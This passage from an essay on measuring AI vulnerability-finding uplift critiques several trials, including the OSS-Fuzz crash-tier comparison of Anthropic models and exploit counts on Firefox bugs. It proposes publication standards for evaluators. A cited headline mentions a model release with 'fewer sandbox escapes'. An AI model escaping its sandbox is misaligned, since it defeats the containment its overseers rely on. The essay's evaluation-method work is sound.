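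When every finder searches every target with the same budget, the standard version of this regression gives the ratio of the total yields. For the three rows of the example pool table, that is 115/63, or 1.8. The true uplifts in those rows are 1.4, 3.0 and 5.0, so 1.8 is wrong for all three. It is closest to the uplift on unsearched code because most of the finds come from that code. Adding a term that lets each finder's advantage change with prior scrutiny would fix this.

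Kim and colleagues' Windows trial shows the same problem in real data. The simple regression would give an uplift of 2.1, but GPT-6 Sol found 2.5 times as many bugs as Claude Opus 5 in the three disk-image parsers and the same number in the other components. If the bugs were independent, a difference this large between the parsers and the other components would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, although that figure overstates the evidence because the parsers stood out only after the results were in.

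In the example pool, the new finder's advantage is greatest where few bugs are left, but Sol's was greatest where both models found the most. Testers therefore shouldn't assume which way uplift will change from one target to another.

Uncertainty in the regression depends more on the number of targets than on the number of runs. A hundred runs on one program can show precisely how two finders compare on that program, but the next program may contain a different mix of bugs. One way to account for this is to draw targets at random from the trial, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the uplift, repeating this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the uplift, but with only three or four targets that interval isn't reliable.

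### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on a thousand projects

Carlini and colleagues describe a comparison by Anthropic with far more targets than any of the trials above. Anthropic ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds input into a program. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

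| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview crashed a little over twice as many entry points as either.

Luck can't explain the gap. Anthropic doesn't give the number of entry points that only one model crashed, but it can't be more than 595 + 275 = 870, so McNemar's statistic is at least 118. Each project has about seven entry points, which may share bugs, but dividing all the counts by seven still gives a statistic of about 17.

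The twofold ratio is harder to interpret as a measure of skill. It counts entry points rather than bugs, so one bug behind three entry points can count three times, while five bugs behind one entry point count once. Counting several bugs as one makes finders look more alike. If an entry point has five bugs, a finder that catches each with probability 0.1 will crash it 41% of the time, and one that catches each with probability 0.3 will crash it 83% of the time. The second finder is three times as likely to catch each bug but crashes only about twice as many entry points. Giving each model one run may also not give them equal budgets, since one model may work much longer than another before stopping.

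All these projects had been through OSS-Fuzz, so the ratio applies to bugs that fuzzing had missed. Carlini and colleagues consider such code a good test because almost all the trivial bugs are gone. But Mythos Preview's lead could be smaller in code that nobody has fuzzed, where even a weaker model would find plenty of bugs. The trial included no unfuzzed projects to check this. It also graded crashes, so it provides little evidence about skill at finding logic bugs.

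Mythos Preview's lead is much larger at the top tiers, but reaching those tiers takes skill at exploiting bugs as well as finding them. Aggarwal and Singh blur this distinction when they see "radically different capture capability" in another Anthropic test, in which Opus 4.6 turned Firefox bugs into working attacks twice and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every attempt started from a crash someone had already found. The ninetyfold difference is therefore in exploiting bugs, and it shouldn't be used to compare how well the models find them.

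Anthropic later narrowed the OSS-Fuzz test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with inputs already known to cause a crash. The results for four newer models come from the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and for Opus 5, in which Anthropic also reports the score of the older Opus 4.8:

| Model | Entry points with any crash | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
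| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Anthropic has since removed most of the entry points where no crash was known, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier results, in which Mythos Preview crashed about 9% of the entry points. Removing entry points that no model can crash raises every model's percentage but leaves the ratios between models unchanged.

Three of the models each found about 79% of the bugs. They may be equally good at finding these bugs, or none of them may be able to find the remaining fifth at this budget, in which case the test can no longer detect an improvement. More runs or a larger budget would help show which explanation is right.

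Mythos 5.1's lead over Mythos 5, 17 top scores to 13, is too small to establish the step up that Anthropic describes. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on the same 13 targets and four more, two equally good models that differed on four targets would have one model or the other win all four one time in eight. Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, 17 to 4, is much too large to put down to chance.

### How close have the other trials come?

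No trial here meets every requirement, but between them they meet most.

| Trial | Requirements met | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz | Very many common targets, automatic grading | One run per entry point, no count of distinct bugs |
| Kim and colleagues, Windows | Same components, equal token budgets, confirmed bugs matched by fix | No grouping of targets by prior scrutiny |
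| Mitchell, on Echo's trial | Same code, harness and validation | Counts potential issues, only three projects |
| Groß, V8 | Same new code, developers' fixes as confirmation | Live code, unequal budgets, one project |
| David and Gervais, six bugs | Same files, harness and limits, three runs, matching by root cause | Only six bugs, all already known |

Kim and colleagues' trial is probably the best model for measuring yield on undiscovered bugs. It would be much more informative about uplift if it added repeated runs and a set of heavily searched open-source projects. The OSS-Fuzz comparison has the opposite strengths, and Anthropic could improve it without rerunning anything by grouping the crashes by root cause and publishing which model found each one.

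Any such trial will soon be out of date. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of a better bug finder two weeks before Mitchell's article on Echo's test of Mythos 5.1. Testers can run a new model on an old snapshot, but the model's training data may include the fixes. If each new trial includes the same baseline finder, testers can compare results across snapshots, at least roughly.

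### What an evaluator should publish

- The exact version of every target, when and how the testers chose it, and its results even if no finder found anything.
- The exact model identifier, harness, prompts and limits for each finder. A label alone can be wrong, as David and Gervais's "Claude Opus 4.7" probably was.
- The number of reports, the number that somebody checked and the number confirmed, as three separate figures.
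- A table with a row for each confirmed bug and a column for each run, showing which runs caught it. For bugs that are still secret, testers can publish a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that later proves they haven't altered the report. Carlini and colleagues did this for some of Mythos Preview's finds.
- Yield at several budgets, in tokens and in money, with failed runs included.
- Each finder's results on the planted bugs.
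- Uplift for each target and each level of difficulty, with intervals that allow for the number of targets.
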